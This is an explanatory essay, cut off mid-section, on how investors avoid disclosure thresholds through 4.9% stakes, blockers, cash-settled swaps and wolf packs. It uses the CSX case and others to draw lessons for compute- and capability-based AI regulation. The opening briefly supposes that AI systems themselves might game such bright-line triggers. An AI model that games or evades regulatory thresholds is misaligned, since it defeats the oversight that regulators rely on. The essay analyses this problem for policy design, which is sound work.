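# How investors evade ownership disclosure thresholds, and what this means for capability-based AI review

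## What is a bright-line trigger, and why do regulators use one?

A bright-line trigger is a rule that imposes a duty once a measured quantity passes a set value. In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose this in a public filing, while an investor with 4.9% need not. Lawmakers have started to draw similar lines for artificial intelligence, where a developer's duties may begin once the computation used to develop a model exceeds a set number of operations. Such rules give people a reason to arrange their affairs to avoid triggering the duty. Investors have had more than half a century to do this with ownership disclosure, so their behaviour is a useful guide to what AI developers, or AI systems themselves, might do.

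### Rules and standards

The alternative to a bright line is a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, which a court or regulator applies case by case. Louis Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, defines the difference purely by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while judges or officials give a standard its content afterwards. For example, a rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, whereas a standard would forbid releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance qualified. The difference is a matter of degree. If everyone knows that the court will rely on a particular government study, the standard works almost as well as a list.

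Rules cost more to write than standards because someone has to do the studies first, but they are cheaper to use afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that people are more likely to follow rules because they can work out what a rule means for them at little expense. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often. Kaplow's example is dry cleaning, where it would be wasteful for every small shop to commission its own research on how to dispose of solvents, and even more wasteful for courts to repeat that research in each dispute. Share purchases are far more frequent than solvent disposal, so the case for a numerical threshold is strong. A numerical threshold also treats people alike, since two investors with 6% of the same class of shares have both crossed it, whatever an official thinks of either.

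A numerical threshold fits some cases badly. A pension fund with 6% may never want to influence the company, while a hostile buyer with 4.9% may already be planning to replace its directors. Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, suggests letting officials and citizens soften rules in some circumstances, though every such exception makes the rule less certain. Another problem is that people can see exactly where the threshold is. Kaplow concedes that in areas such as tax evasion, specifying a law in detail in advance can make it easier to evade, so some uncertainty or complexity may be desirable.

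### The six parts of a trigger

A drafter has to define five things besides the number before a trigger can be applied, though public argument tends to focus on the number. The table lists all six and shows how each is defined under Section 13(d) of the US Securities Exchange Act, which sets the 5% threshold.

| Part | What the drafter has to fix | Section 13(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What counts | Beneficial ownership: the power to vote or sell shares |
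| Line | The value that sets off the duty | More than 5% of a class of voting shares |
| Unit | Whose amounts to add up | One person, including holdings through companies that person controls, or a group acting together |
| Clock | When to count, and how soon the duty falls due | For most active investors, five business days after crossing the line |
| Measurer | Who does the counting | The investor |
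| Duty | What has to happen next | A public filing on Schedule 13D or Schedule 13G |

Congress added Section 13(d) in 1968 through the Williams Act because it was concerned about cash tender offers, which are public bids to buy shares directly from their holders at a stated price. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Rondeau v. Mosinee Paper Corp.* (1975) that Congress wanted shareholders facing such a bid to have adequate information about the bidder's qualifications and intentions. Congress did not want to give managers a weapon against takeovers, and the drafters wrote of taking "extreme care" to favour neither side. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, described a broader purpose in *GAF Corp. v. Milstein* (1971), which was to alert the market to every large, rapid accumulation of shares that might shift control of a company. On this broader account, an investor who builds a stake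 without disclosing it does harm even if no bid follows.

Congress lowered the disclosure threshold from 10% to 5% at the end of 1970, as a lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court during the argument in *Rondeau*. Companies themselves had not changed, but an investor with 7% now had to file.

Beneficial ownership is the least familiar of the six parts. The law treats whoever can vote shares or decide whether to sell them as their beneficial owner. Investors often hold shares through banks, funds and subsidiaries, so a count based on registered names would miss many holdings. According to Proskauer's *A Practical Guide to the Regulation of Hedge Fund Trading Activities*, a law firm's handbook for fund managers, an investor must also count shares over which it will gain such power within 60 days. Shares it has a right to buy next month therefore count today, but shares it can't buy for six months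 generally don't. If an investor acquires the right in order to influence control of the company, it must count the shares at once, even if it can't buy them within 60 days.

Under the group rule, the law treats investors who act together as one owner and adds up their shares. If four investors with 2% each act together, they hold 8% and owe a filing, even though none of them has crossed the 5% line individually. Without this rule, the 5% line would apply only to people who bought alone.

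Which form an investor files depends on its intentions. On Schedule 13D, the long form, an investor gives its identity, the source of its money and any plans it has for the company. Schedule 13G, the short form, is mostly for investors who are not seeking control. *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023), a rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, keeps the short form open to institutions such as banks and insurers that buy in the ordinary course of business, and to other passive investors with less than 20%. It also cut the deadline for an initial Schedule 13D from ten calendar days to five business days. Institutions that qualify for the short form generally have until 45 days after the end of the quarter to file.

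Section 13(d) is therefore less purely a bright line than its reputation suggests. The 5% threshold is a rule, but the test of whether an investor has the purpose or effect of influencing control is much closer to a standard. The SEC treats it as a question of facts and circumstances, and for that reason has avoided giving extensive guidance. An investor can know exactly whether it has crossed 5% and still be unsure which form it must file.

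The investor also counts its own holdings, which is sensible up to a point. Kaplow finds that self-reporting tends to be efficient when people can learn about their own conduct far more cheaply than the government can, and an investor knows its own trades best. But he notes that under a more detailed self-reporting regime, some people gather information only to decide how best to report what they did, without improving their behaviour.

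### What an investor gains from delay

Suppose a company has 100 million shares trading at $20. An investor thinks the company is badly run, wants to buy 8 million shares, and expects the price to rise to $22 once the market learns of its stake and its plans. (The figures are invented, and they ignore the effect of the investor's own buying on the price.)

If the stake becomes public when the investor reaches 5 million shares, the first 5 million cost $100 million and the remaining 3 million cost $66 million, for a total of $166 million. If the investor can finish buying before anyone finds out, all 8 million cost $160 million. The $6 million saved comes from the people who sold the last 3 million shares at $20 and would have received $22 after an announcement.

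The SEC had this kind of loss in mind when it proposed the shorter deadline, arguing that a long delay leaves people trading at the wrong price. In *Rondeau*, the Supreme Court doubted that the Williams Act gave any remedy for that loss, because the Act's main purpose was to help shareholders respond to a tender offer. It added, however, that sellers who had received too little could sue for damages. The SEC and the Court disagree about whom the law protects, but nobody disputes that a buyer with a price-moving secret does better by keeping it for longer.

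Delaying a filing also helps an investor who expects a fight with the company's managers. A filing alerts the managers, who can then put their own case to shareholders or prepare a defence, so the investor would like to own as much as possible before then.

### Why investors stop just short of the line

The investor can also stay below the threshold. Suppose an investor holds 4.9 million shares in the same company and is considering buying another 200,000. At an expected gain of $2 a share, the extra purchase is worth $400,000. But it would raise the investor's stake from 4.9% to 5.1%, and the investor would have to disclose the full 5.1%. If the investor expects publicity to cost it more than $400,000, through legal work, rival buyers or a forewarned management, it is better off stopping at 4.9%.

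An investor has a motive to stop just below the threshold because, under Section 13(d), a single additional share takes it from no filing to a full one. If duties grew gradually with the size of a stake, the last 200,000 shares would add only a little duty, and the investor would have no special reason to stop there. Duties jump again at 10%, where an investor must start reporting its trades and must give the company any profit from buying and selling the company's shares within six months.

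Kaplow describes a similar jump in the law of negligence, where slightly more care can free a person from a large liability. People who are unsure how much care a court will demand may take too much, though great uncertainty can also have the opposite effect. A precise threshold can therefore let people get closer to it than a vague one would. Lawyers routinely help investors stay just below such a threshold. Proskauer describes a fund that owns 4% of a company along with warrants, which are rights to buy new shares, for another 2%. The fund would be over the threshold if it could use all of its warrants at once, so its lawyers add a clause that bars it from using them to go above 4.9%. Practitioners call this clause a blocker, and the SEC accepts it in principle.

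### Avoidance, evasion and late filing

Stopping at 4.9% is avoidance, which means lawfully arranging to stay outside a rule. Evasion is unlawful because the investor has in substance crossed the threshold and hides it, for instance by putting shares in the names of friends who follow its orders. The term "gaming" covers both.

The Superior Oil Company sold fuel to shrimp packers at their wharves in Biloxi, Mississippi, and the packers took it by boat to fishermen in Louisiana. Mississippi taxed gasoline sales, but the Constitution limited the state's power to tax commerce between states, so the company had each boat's master sign a paper stating that the fuel remained company property until it reached Louisiana. In *Superior Oil Co. v. Mississippi* (1930), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the tax. Justice Holmes did not hold the company's motive against it. The meaning of a line in the law,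 he wrote, is that "you intentionally may go as close to it as you can" without passing it. The company lost because, despite the paper, the packers had the fuel from the moment of delivery and could do what they liked with it.

The test does not always give an easy answer. Holmes admitted that the case was near the line, and two justices dissented. But the test rightly focuses on whether the arrangement changes anything besides the paperwork. A blocker passes if it actually stops the fund from getting the votes. Proskauer is less confident about an investor who has put two directors on the company's nine-member board and might persuade the company to waive the clause. A blocker that its holder can indirectly remove starts to resemble Superior Oil's paperwork, and the SEC or a court may disregard it.

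Late filing breaks the law, but it need not involve any plan to evade it. Francis Rondeau, a businessman in Mosinee, Wisconsin, began buying shares in the local paper company in April 1971, some in his own name and some through businesses and a foundation he controlled. By 17 May he had 40,413 of slightly more than 800,000 shares, just over 5%, and had ten days to file. He kept buying without filing. By 30 July he had more than 60,000 shares, or about 7.5%, a stake that would have required no filing a year earlier. That day the company's chairman wrote to him about rumours and a possible problem under securities law. Rondeau stopped placing orders, consulted his lawyer, and filed on 25 August, about three months late.

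The company alleged a scheme to defraud. Rondeau said he had not known about the rule, and the trial court found no basis for disputing his claim. An appeals court nevertheless ruled that he should be barred for five years from voting the shares he had bought between the due date and the filing. The Supreme Court reversed because the company had not shown the irreparable harm that an injunction requires.

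Rondeau bought steadily past the disclosure threshold, through several names and without filing, much as someone deliberately concealing a stake would have. Only evidence about his state of mind distinguished his case from deliberate evasion, so a count of late filings is not a count of evasion. The SEC acts without waiting for proof of a scheme, and in recent years it has brought batches of cases against unrelated investors for late or improper filings.

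### The same six parts in AI rules

An AI rule with a bright-line trigger requires the same six decisions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled. In a compute threshold, that total is the quantity and the line is a figure such as 10^25 FLOP. The unit is harder to settle because there is no agreed way to measure training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of a model's main training, while the total under the EU's AI Act also includes later work to improve the model before release. The clock can start early, since developers can estimate compute before training begins. The developer usually does the counting, and the duty may be to report the model or to test it for dangerous abilities. A capability threshold replaces compute with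 what the model can do, such as whether it would help a non-expert make a biological weapon. The quantity is then performance on tests, and the line is the level the rule-maker considers dangerous. Someone still has to decide which versions of the model to test, at what stage and by whom, and what the developer must do if the model crosses the line.

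## How do swaps give an investor a stake that need not be disclosed?

An investor can profit from a rising share price without beneficially owning any shares by signing a contract with a bank, usually a cash-settled total return swap. The bank pays the investor whatever a given number of shares earn, and the investor pays the bank interest. Because the swap gives the investor no shares or votes, it generally doesn't count toward the 5% disclosure threshold, so the investor can build an economic stake of 10% or more without filing.

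### How the swap works

The company in the earlier example has 100 million shares trading at $20, and an investor already holds 4.9 million of them. The investor asks a bank for a swap on another 4.5 million shares, worth $90 million. No shares change hands between them. The investor promises to pay interest on the $90 million, and the bank promises to pay any rise in the share price and any dividends. If the price falls, the investor pays the bank the difference. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011), compared such an investor's return to that of someone who buys shares with borrowed money.

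The bank now stands to lose $4.5 million for every dollar the share price rises. Banks offer swaps to earn interest and fees and rarely want to bet on the price, so the bank will probably buy 4.5 million shares in the market. Its gains on those shares would then cover what it owes the investor. Traders call this purchase a hedge. The swap doesn't require it, but both sides expect it.

The investor next signs an identical swap with a second bank. If one bank had supplied both swaps, its hedge would have been 9% of the company, and the bank would have had to file. With 4.5% each, neither bank crosses the disclosure threshold. The investor has 4.9% in shares and 9% in swaps, so it gains or loses as if it owned 13.9% of the company, and nobody has to file.

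Suppose the price rises to $22 over three months and the banks charge 5% a year. The investor's shares gain $9.8 million, and its swaps pay $18 million less $2.25 million in interest. Had the price fallen to $18, the investor would have lost $9.8 million on its shares and owed the banks $20.25 million. (These figures are invented, and they leave out the collateral that banks demand and the effect of all this buying on the price.)

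To get votes, the investor ends the swaps at $22 and collects its $18 million gain. The banks still hold the 9 million shares they bought as a hedge. Without the swaps, they would lose money if the price fell, so they have good reason to sell, and the investor is the obvious buyer. The investor pays $198 million for the shares, or $180 million after subtracting its gain on the swaps. Excluding interest, that is $20 a share, the price before the market knew anything. The investor crosses 5% only when it buys these shares, and it then has five business days to file, by which time it can own 13.9% of the company.

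This last step depends on the banks' cooperation, because a cash-settled swap, unlike one settled in shares, gives the investor no right to the shares. If the banks promised to sell their hedge shares to the investor, that right could itself count as beneficial ownership, so the investor does better to rely on the banks' self-interest.

Until the swaps end, the banks can vote the hedge shares. A bank that values the investor's business might vote the way the investor would like without being asked. It might also not vote at all, which helps the investor too. If the banks don't vote their 9 million shares, the investor's 4.9 million make up about 5.4% of the remaining 91 million.

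### Hidden ownership

Two law professors, Henry Hu and Bernard Black, described this strategy in 2006 and named it "hidden (morphable) ownership". As Hu (2022) explains in *Governance and the Decoupling of Debt and Equity*, the ownership is hidden because disclosure rules arguably don't cover it, and morphable because the investor may be able to turn it into full ownership when it needs the votes. The case for disclosure would be much weaker if the investor could never obtain the shares, because it would then only have a bet on their price, and shareholders worried about a change of control would have little need to know about that.

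Perry Corporation, a US hedge fund, was an early user of the strategy. In 2001 it was a large shareholder in Rubicon, a listed New Zealand company, and New Zealand required disclosure of 5% stakes. Perry sold 31 million shares to two banks and at the same time took out swaps on the same number. It then gave notice that it no longer held 5%. A year later, just in time to vote at Rubicon's annual meeting, Perry ended the swaps, bought the shares back and revealed a 16% stake. Its economic interest had stayed the same throughout. New Zealand's Court of Appeal thought it almost certain that the banks would sell Perry the shares if they held them and Perry wanted them, but still ruled in Perry's favour.

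Disclosure rules count votes. That count also measures economic stakes when each share carries both votes and profits. But a swap lets the investor keep the profits while a bank holds the votes, so the investor's stake goes uncounted. A compute threshold would have a similar weakness if a developer could make a model more capable through work that the rule doesn't count.

### *CSX* and the anti-evasion rule

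The main American test of the strategy began in 2006, when The Children's Investment Fund (TCI), a London hedge fund, decided that the railroad CSX could be worth more under different policies or managers. TCI bought about 4.5% of CSX's shares and took out swaps on roughly another 14%. *CSX Corporation v. The Children's Investment Fund* (Heaton 2009) reports that TCI divided the swaps among eight banks, and that its emails discussed keeping each bank's shareholding below 5%. TCI admitted that it wanted to avoid the higher price it would have paid once others knew of its interest. A second hedge fund, 3G, also invested in CSX, but its shares and swaps together never passed 5%, so it could safely use a single bank.

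When CSX showed little interest in TCI's proposals, TCI prepared for a proxy fight, a contest for other shareholders' votes. It cut back its swaps and bought more shares, because it couldn't be certain how the banks would vote their shares. TCI and 3G filed a Schedule 13D in December 2007, and in January they proposed their own candidates for some seats on CSX's board. CSX sued in March 2008, arguing that the funds should have filed much earlier.

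The banks' shares could be counted as TCI's under either of two SEC rules. Rule 13d-3(a) is the ordinary definition of beneficial ownership. Rule 13d-3(b) is an anti-evasion clause that covers anyone who uses a contract to avoid acquiring beneficial ownership as part of a plan or scheme to evade the reporting requirements. A week before the decision, a senior SEC official wrote to the judge, Lewis Kaplan. According to Willkie (2008), a law firm's summary of the case for its clients, the SEC's staff would have counted the shares as TCI's only if the transaction was a sham or created a false appearance.

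Judge Kaplan rejected the staff's position in *CSX Corp. v. Children's Inv. Fund Management (UK)* (2008). He ruled that TCI had used the swaps to evade disclosure, and he counted the banks' shares as TCI's under Rule 13d-3(b). He did not decide whether TCI also had power over those shares under Rule 13d-3(a), though his findings suggested that it did. As Hu recounts, the banks had matched the swaps almost one for one with shares bought within a day of each swap. TCI had also moved swaps on 28 million shares to Deutsche Bank, largely because its managing partner believed he could influence how the bank voted. (CSX's lawyers had engaged Hu in the case, so he is not neutral.)

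This ruling is harder to justify than the one in *Superior Oil*. The company's paperwork in that case changed nothing, but with swaps, TCI had to buy shares before it could count on the votes. Heaton also sets out the defence that, if swaps lawfully kept TCI's stake private, dividing them among eight banks only preserved that privacy. He nevertheless finds Kaplan's conclusion reasonable, because the rule's test is whether an investor meant to avoid disclosure by deception, and an investor can mean to do that while sincerely believing it is legal.

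The deception was at most partial. TCI had told CSX about its swaps, and in April 2007 CSX reported in a public filing that TCI had a "significant economic position" in shares and derivatives. Investors who read the filing knew that TCI was interested, although the description gave no percentage. Heaton also points out that a rule based on intent has the odd effect that an investor who is willing to reveal its swaps if asked has no duty to report them, because it isn't evading anything, while an investor who does intend to evade won't report them either.

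Law (2009), in *The Derailment of Section 13(D) Liability after CSX v. Children's Investment Fund*, objected that other federal appeals courts had required actual control over the shares. Law argued that the SEC, rather than judges, should make any change to the definition.

The appeal took three years. The judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed about when, if ever, a swap holder owns the bank's shares, so they left the question open. They cancelled Kaplan's order against future violations and sent the case back for findings on whether TCI and 3G had formed a group to buy ordinary shares. By then, the funds had long since voted their shares and won seats on CSX's board.

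One of the judges, Ralph Winter, explained separately why he would not have counted the swaps. He argued that a swap is a poor tool for taking control unless the bank has agreed to hand over its shares or vote them as the investor wishes, because the investor pays for the swap and then has to buy the shares at the market price. The worked example suggests that he overstated this cost. If the share price has risen, the gain on the swap covers the rise, so the investor's main cost is the interest.

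Winter's other argument is stronger. Section 13(d) sets a precise trigger, and investors gain little from long lawsuits about someone's state of mind, because the disputed information goes stale so quickly. If everyone knows what an investor must disclose, they can allow for what they haven't seen. This argument supports a bright-line rule even though it would miss some large stakes. Kaplan's approach would catch more of them, but an investor would have to guess how a judge might later interpret its motives.

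### Schaeffler, Porsche and Archegos

In 2008 Schaeffler, a family-owned German maker of bearings, bid for Continental, a much larger tyre and car-parts company. Germany's lowest disclosure threshold was 3%, and Schaeffler held slightly less than that in shares. Hu puts its effective stake at 36%, including 28% in cash-settled swaps, none of which it had disclosed. BaFin, the German regulator, concluded that Schaeffler had broken no law. Continental's managers opposed the bid but accepted an improved offer within weeks, and Schaeffler became the dominant shareholder. After this and similar cases, Britain and the EU changed their rules and now count such swaps towards their thresholds.

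Porsche used cash-settled options, which pay the holder the amount by which a share's price exceeds an agreed figure. In October 2008 it revealed that it owned 42.6% of Volkswagen and had options on a further 31.5%. The German state of Lower Saxony owned about 20%, which left roughly 6% for everyone else. Many hedge funds had sold Volkswagen short, which means they had borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. When they all tried to buy at once, there weren't enough shares for sale, and Volkswagen was briefly the most valuable company in the world. Law cites press estimates that the hedge funds lost more than $20 billion. Porsche's takeover attempt still failed. Its debts became unmanageable in 2009, and Volkswagen ended up buying Porsche's car business.

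Archegos Capital Management, the private investment firm of Bill Hwang, used swaps with several banks to bet heavily on a small number of companies, without trying to take them over. According to US prosecutors, its positions reached about $160 billion in March 2021 and gave it exposure to more than half of the freely traded shares in the media company ViacomCBS. Each bank could see only its own swaps with Archegos. When ViacomCBS's share price dropped, Archegos couldn't pay what it owed, and the banks hurried to sell the shares they held as hedges. Together they lost about $10 billion, including more than $5 billion at Credit Suisse. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

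Different people lost money in each case, so they needed different information. Continental's shareholders might have held out for a higher price if they had known that a bidder was already accumulating exposure. A filing within a week or so of the bidder crossing 5% would have helped them. Archegos's banks needed to know quickly how much their client owed elsewhere, whether or not Archegos wanted any influence over ViacomCBS.

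### How US rules changed after *CSX*

Section 766 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the SEC treat a swap as beneficial ownership only if it first consults the banking regulators and the Treasury, and finds both that the swap carries benefits "comparable to direct ownership" and that counting it is necessary to achieve the purposes of Section 13. A cash-settled swap carries no votes, so the SEC would struggle to make the first finding. Hu concludes that Section 766 effectively prevents the SEC from counting these swaps towards the 5% threshold.

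In 2011, however, the SEC readopted its existing ownership rules for swaps, including the anti-evasion clause. A swap can therefore still count as ownership if it comes with voting power or is part of a scheme to evade reporting. The appeals court in *CSX* did not examine the anti-evasion clause, so investors can't be sure how broadly it applies.

The Dodd-Frank Act also gave the SEC power to require reports of large swap positions. The SEC proposed using that power in December 2021, largely because of Archegos. Rule 10B-1 would have required a public report by the next business day from anyone whose swaps on a company's shares reached $300 million or exceeded 5% of the shares. Anyone whose swaps exceeded half of either threshold would have had to count their ordinary shares toward it.

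The investor in the worked example has swaps worth $180 million, or $278 million with its shares, which would have been below the $300 million threshold. But it would still have had to report, because its swaps covered 9% of the company's shares. The dollar threshold would have mattered more at large companies, since Hu calculates that $300 million was only about 1% of the value of the median S&P 500 company.

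Hu thought this mismatch would do harm. Under the SEC's plans, an investor who bought 5% of such a company in ordinary shares would have had five days to disclose it, while an investor with 1% in swaps would have had one day. Activist investors, who buy stakes to press for changes, pay for work that also benefits other shareholders, and early disclosure reduces their reward. Hu proposed giving swaps the same threshold and deadline as shares. This would have suited a rule about corporate control but been less useful to a bank trying to spot another Archegos.

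A second proposal, in February 2022, covered cash-settled derivatives other than swaps, such as certain options. Anyone holding them to influence control of a company would have counted as a beneficial owner of the underlying shares. In October 2023 the SEC decided against this and issued guidance on how its existing rules apply. The law firm Pillsbury explains that a holder may already be a beneficial owner if the derivative gives it voting or investment power, or if it acquired the derivative as part of a scheme to evade reporting.

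The SEC now requires anyone who files a Schedule 13D to disclose all derivatives based on the company's shares, including cash-settled ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Adopts Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules*. This tells the market more about investors who have already crossed 5%, but the requirement doesn't apply to an investor who stays at 4.9%.

The SEC withdrew its proposed Rule 10B-1 in June 2025, along with other unfinished proposals. That left an investor with 4.9% in shares and 9% in swaps in the position TCI had sought. The investor had nothing to file, provided it had no understanding with its banks and no court found a scheme to evade disclosure.

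### Do swaps mainly serve concealment?

*The Longs and Shorts of Hedge Funds* (Kwan, Liu and Liu, 2026) found that hedge funds used swaps more heavily for short positions, which profit when a price falls, than for long positions, which profit when a price rises. US ownership disclosure can't explain this difference, because Section 13(d) doesn't cover short positions. Funds that used swaps mainly to get around it would use them mostly for long positions. The paper's data came from a company that runs portfolio software for hedge funds, and covered about a fifth of the global industry by the market value of its positions. For the average stock, swaps made up about 15% of the funds' gross positions, meaning long and short positions added together.

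Kwan and colleagues also found that swaps were more common in small, cheap and thinly traded stocks, where buying or borrowing shares costs more. They take this as a sign that funds choose swaps when swaps are the more efficient way to get a position. That is plausible, but a wish for secrecy could also explain some of the pattern for long positions, because a fund needs much less money to reach 5% of a small company. They also found that funds' long swaps tended to rise along with their long shareholdings. This could happen because funds simply wanted more exposure, or because they stopped buying shares at 4.9% and continued with swaps. The data combine all the funds that hold a stock, so they can't distinguish the two explanations.

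Activist investors have the strongest reason to hide a growing stake. Elliott Management, a large activist fund, told the SEC that there was no evidence of investors improperly using derivatives to influence how banks vote or sell their hedge shares. But it acknowledged that part of the appeal of swaps is that they let activists take an economic stake without some of the costs and disclosure obligations of other investments.

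The SEC's economists tried to measure how often activists do this. *Supplemental data and analysis regarding the proposed reporting thresholds* (2023) compares 1,184 initial Schedule 13D filings from about a year with the swaps that dealers and investors had reported to data repositories. The staff found matching swaps for only 11 filings. In nine of these, the investors had held swaps in the 30 reporting days before filing, and in five of the nine, Rule 10B-1 would have required a report of the swaps. On its face, this means activists rarely use swaps to build a stake in secret.

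In The Deal's *SEC Evaluation of Swap Disclosures Misguided* (2023), advisers to companies and to activists both said the comparison was not much use. An adviser to companies pointed out that people buy derivatives to avoid filing a Schedule 13D, so a study of people who filed one examines the wrong investors. This objection is serious, because an investor that holds 4.9% in shares and 9% in swaps, wins its argument with the managers and then sells never appears in the sample. The staff also acknowledged that they could miss swaps held by an investor's affiliates, and a manual search found six more filings with such swaps.

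The staff also looked at activists' swaps whether or not the activists had filed. On any given day, at most 15 activists had a position worth more than 5% of a company. This count is more relevant, but it adds long and short positions together, and the average activist had more short exposure than long. Ele Klein, a lawyer who advises activists, told The Deal that some of the largest positions were probably unrelated to a campaign.

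Individual cases are better evidence of motive. TCI's emails show that it arranged its swaps to prevent disclosure, and HG Vora, a hedge fund that the SEC penalised in 2024, bought swaps before making a filing it owed. In 2023, Elliott reported a 13% economic exposure to the energy company NRG, probably mostly through derivatives, while campaigning to remove NRG's chief executive. Elliott chose to publish that figure, but it would have had to file much earlier if it had held 13% in ordinary shares.

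So most hedge fund swaps probably have little to do with hiding stakes, but a small number of activists have used them to pass 5% without disclosing it. Even a few such cases matter, because they involve the large stakes and possible changes of control that Section 13(d) is meant to reveal. Nobody has established how many there are. The adviser to companies suggested a better test, looking at public campaigns by activists known to use large swap positions and working out how much earlier Rule 10B-1 would have revealed each position.

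## How do investors act together without being counted as one group?

Several investors count as a group under Section 13(d) only if they have some understanding about buying, holding, voting or selling a company's shares. Without such an understanding, funds that buy the same shares at the same time each count only their own holdings, so together they can own far more than 5% without filing. An informal understanding also counts, but it is hard to prove if the investors deny it.

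### What a company or regulator has to prove

As the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026) summarises the test, investors can form a group unintentionally and without a written agreement. Anyone who alleges a group still has to show that the investors had an understanding about the shares themselves. Investors who agree only to press the managers for a new strategy, while each decides alone what to buy and how to vote, probably fall outside the rule.

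Investors have reasons besides publicity to avoid group status. The SEC applies the same group test to the 10% threshold, so three funds with 4% each could have to report their trades and give up short-term profits if they formed a group. Leonard Wood, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, makes a similar point in the firm's *The Wolves Are Howling* (2025), a press report that describes pack-style campaigns as increasingly prominent. A group may also trigger a poison pill, a company defence that dilutes the holding of anyone who passes a set percentage.

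### *Hallwood* and *CSX*

In *Hallwood Realty Partners v. Gotham Partners* (2002), the Second Circuit considered a claim by Hallwood, a listed property partnership, that several investors were secretly working together to take it over. Gotham had bought 14.8% of Hallwood's units, which traded like shares, and had announced that it wanted to remove the general partner. Interstate reached 9%, PMG reached 6.5%, and EFO allegedly had at least 2%, for a total of about 32%. All but EFO had filed individually, so most of the holdings were already public. Hallwood complained that nobody had disclosed a connection between the investors.

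Hallwood had a lot of evidence that the investors had acted as a group. They had met and talked about the company over several years, and Gotham and Interstate had each begun a burst of buying in the same week. A private investigator, hired by Hallwood to pose as a potential investor, testified that a PMG representative had told him of a Gotham-led group, and he produced a tape of a conversation with someone from EFO. The investors replied that each had done its own research and that knowledgeable buyers generally thought the units were cheap. The trial judge found no group, and the appeals court upheld the decision.

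The court in *Hallwood* accepted that circumstantial evidence can prove an informal understanding, and it treated whether one existed as a question of fact. Another trial judge might have believed the investigator. *Unpacking Wolf Packs* (2016), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, therefore overstates the decision when it treats it as a narrow reading of the law that helped such alliances to grow. Still, the case showed that a company could lose even with evidence of meetings, matching purchases and a tape.

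The same court considered the question again in 2011 in *CSX Corp. v. Children's Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP*, the appeal involving the hedge funds TCI and 3G. Judge Kaplan had found that the funds formed a group by 13 February 2007. He relied on their existing relationship, their exchanges of views about CSX, 3G's purchases straight after meetings with TCI, and their parallel preparations for a proxy fight. The appeals court said this wasn't enough, because Kaplan had found "concerted action" but had not specifically found that the funds combined to acquire CSX shares. The date the group formed also mattered, because the funds' ordinary shares together passed 5% by 10 April. If they were already a group, they owed a filing by 20 April, eight months before they made one.

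Judge Winter, writing separately, reviewed the evidence that the funds had an agreement in February. The proxy fight preparations dated from the autumn, so they couldn't show an agreement the previous February. The remaining evidence was a 3G affiliate's investment in TCI and two occasions when 3G bought CSX shares after talking to TCI. Nobody claimed that TCI had also bought shares at those times. TCI had been telling other funds about its plans, which Kaplan saw as an attempt to steer CSX shares towards like-minded investors. Winter saw no evidence that 3G had done more than act on what it heard.

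Two large shareholders who bought independently can discuss what to do about a company without having to file together, as Goldstein (2011) argued in *CSX Decision Narrows Definition of Section 13(d) Groups*. Goldstein, who co-founded the investment firm Bulldog Investors and wrote from an activist's point of view, also concluded that a company must now prove that investors coordinated their purchases. This goes a little too far, because an agreement about voting or selling can also create a group.

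### How a wolf pack forms

A wolf pack is a set of investors who buy into the same company alongside a lead activist without declaring themselves a group. The company from the earlier examples has 100 million shares at $20. A lead activist has quietly bought 4.9 million shares and plans to reach 6 million, which will require a filing. Three other funds learn of or guess the plan, and each buys 3 million shares before the filing appears. The lead then discloses its 6%, and the price rises to $22.

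The pack now owns 15% of the company, but the filing shows only 6%. Each follower has made $6 million on paper, so the lead has in effect rewarded them for their support without paying them anything. If the managers resist, the lead can expect sympathy from the owners of another 9%. (The figures are invented, and they ignore the effect of the buying on the price.)

Funds that buy alongside a lead activist may have had a call from the activist, noticed unusual trading and recognised the kind of company the activist likes, or reached the same view of the company on their own. Only the call comes close to an agreement, and even then the fund may not have promised anything.

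A pack can be large enough to decide who runs a company. According to *Unpacking Wolf Packs*, the lead investor in a fight over the bookseller Barnes & Noble held 18.7%. The whole pack held 36.14%, so it needed less than another 14% of the votes for a majority.

### Evidence that leads recruit their packs

Wong, in *Wolves at the Door*, investigated whether lead activists organise their packs. He studied all 1,922 campaigns in a commercial database that took place between 1990 and 2014 and involved an activist filing a Schedule 13D. He looked at trading before each filing and used hand-collected data to separate the lead's trades from everyone else's.

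On the day the lead investor crossed 5%, trading volume was about 325% of normal, and most of the trading came from other investors. Over the 60 days before disclosure, other investors' abnormal trading added up to about 9% of the company's shares, while the median lead investor held 6%.

It is odd that outsiders trade so heavily on the crossing date, because they don't learn the date until the filing. Wong found that sudden changes in market conditions could not fully account for the spike. He also found that an institution was more likely to accumulate shares during an activist's campaign if it had done so in an earlier campaign by the same activist. He concludes that lead activists tip off institutions they already know.

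Packs were also more common at companies with strong takeover defences, where an activist has a greater need for allies whose shares aren't counted with its own. Campaigns with a pack had a 6% higher success rate, though this may be partly because funds prefer to join campaigns that look likely to win.

*Wolves at the Door* says in its published abstract that its tests "rule out" spontaneous formation, which is too strong. Traders can buy and sell the same shares several times in 60 days, so abnormal volume of 9% needn't mean that anyone ended up owning 9% of the company. The lead investor may also wait for a busy day to buy, so that a large order attracts less attention. Heavy trading by others would then coincide with the day it crosses the threshold, even if none of them had communicated. Wong's tests account for this only to the extent that they capture whatever made the day busy.

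The repeat partnerships also have an innocent explanation. A fund that has followed one activist successfully may have learned to recognise its methods, and so will follow it more quickly the next time. The data contain no messages or calls, so they can't show what any lead told its followers or what the followers agreed to do.

### How a pack could form without agreement

*Wolf Pack Activism* (Brav, Dasgupta and Mathews, 2017) examines why small funds support activist campaigns. Supporting a campaign takes time and effort, but if it succeeds, every shareholder gains from the higher price, including those who did nothing. A small fund would therefore seem better off leaving the work to others.

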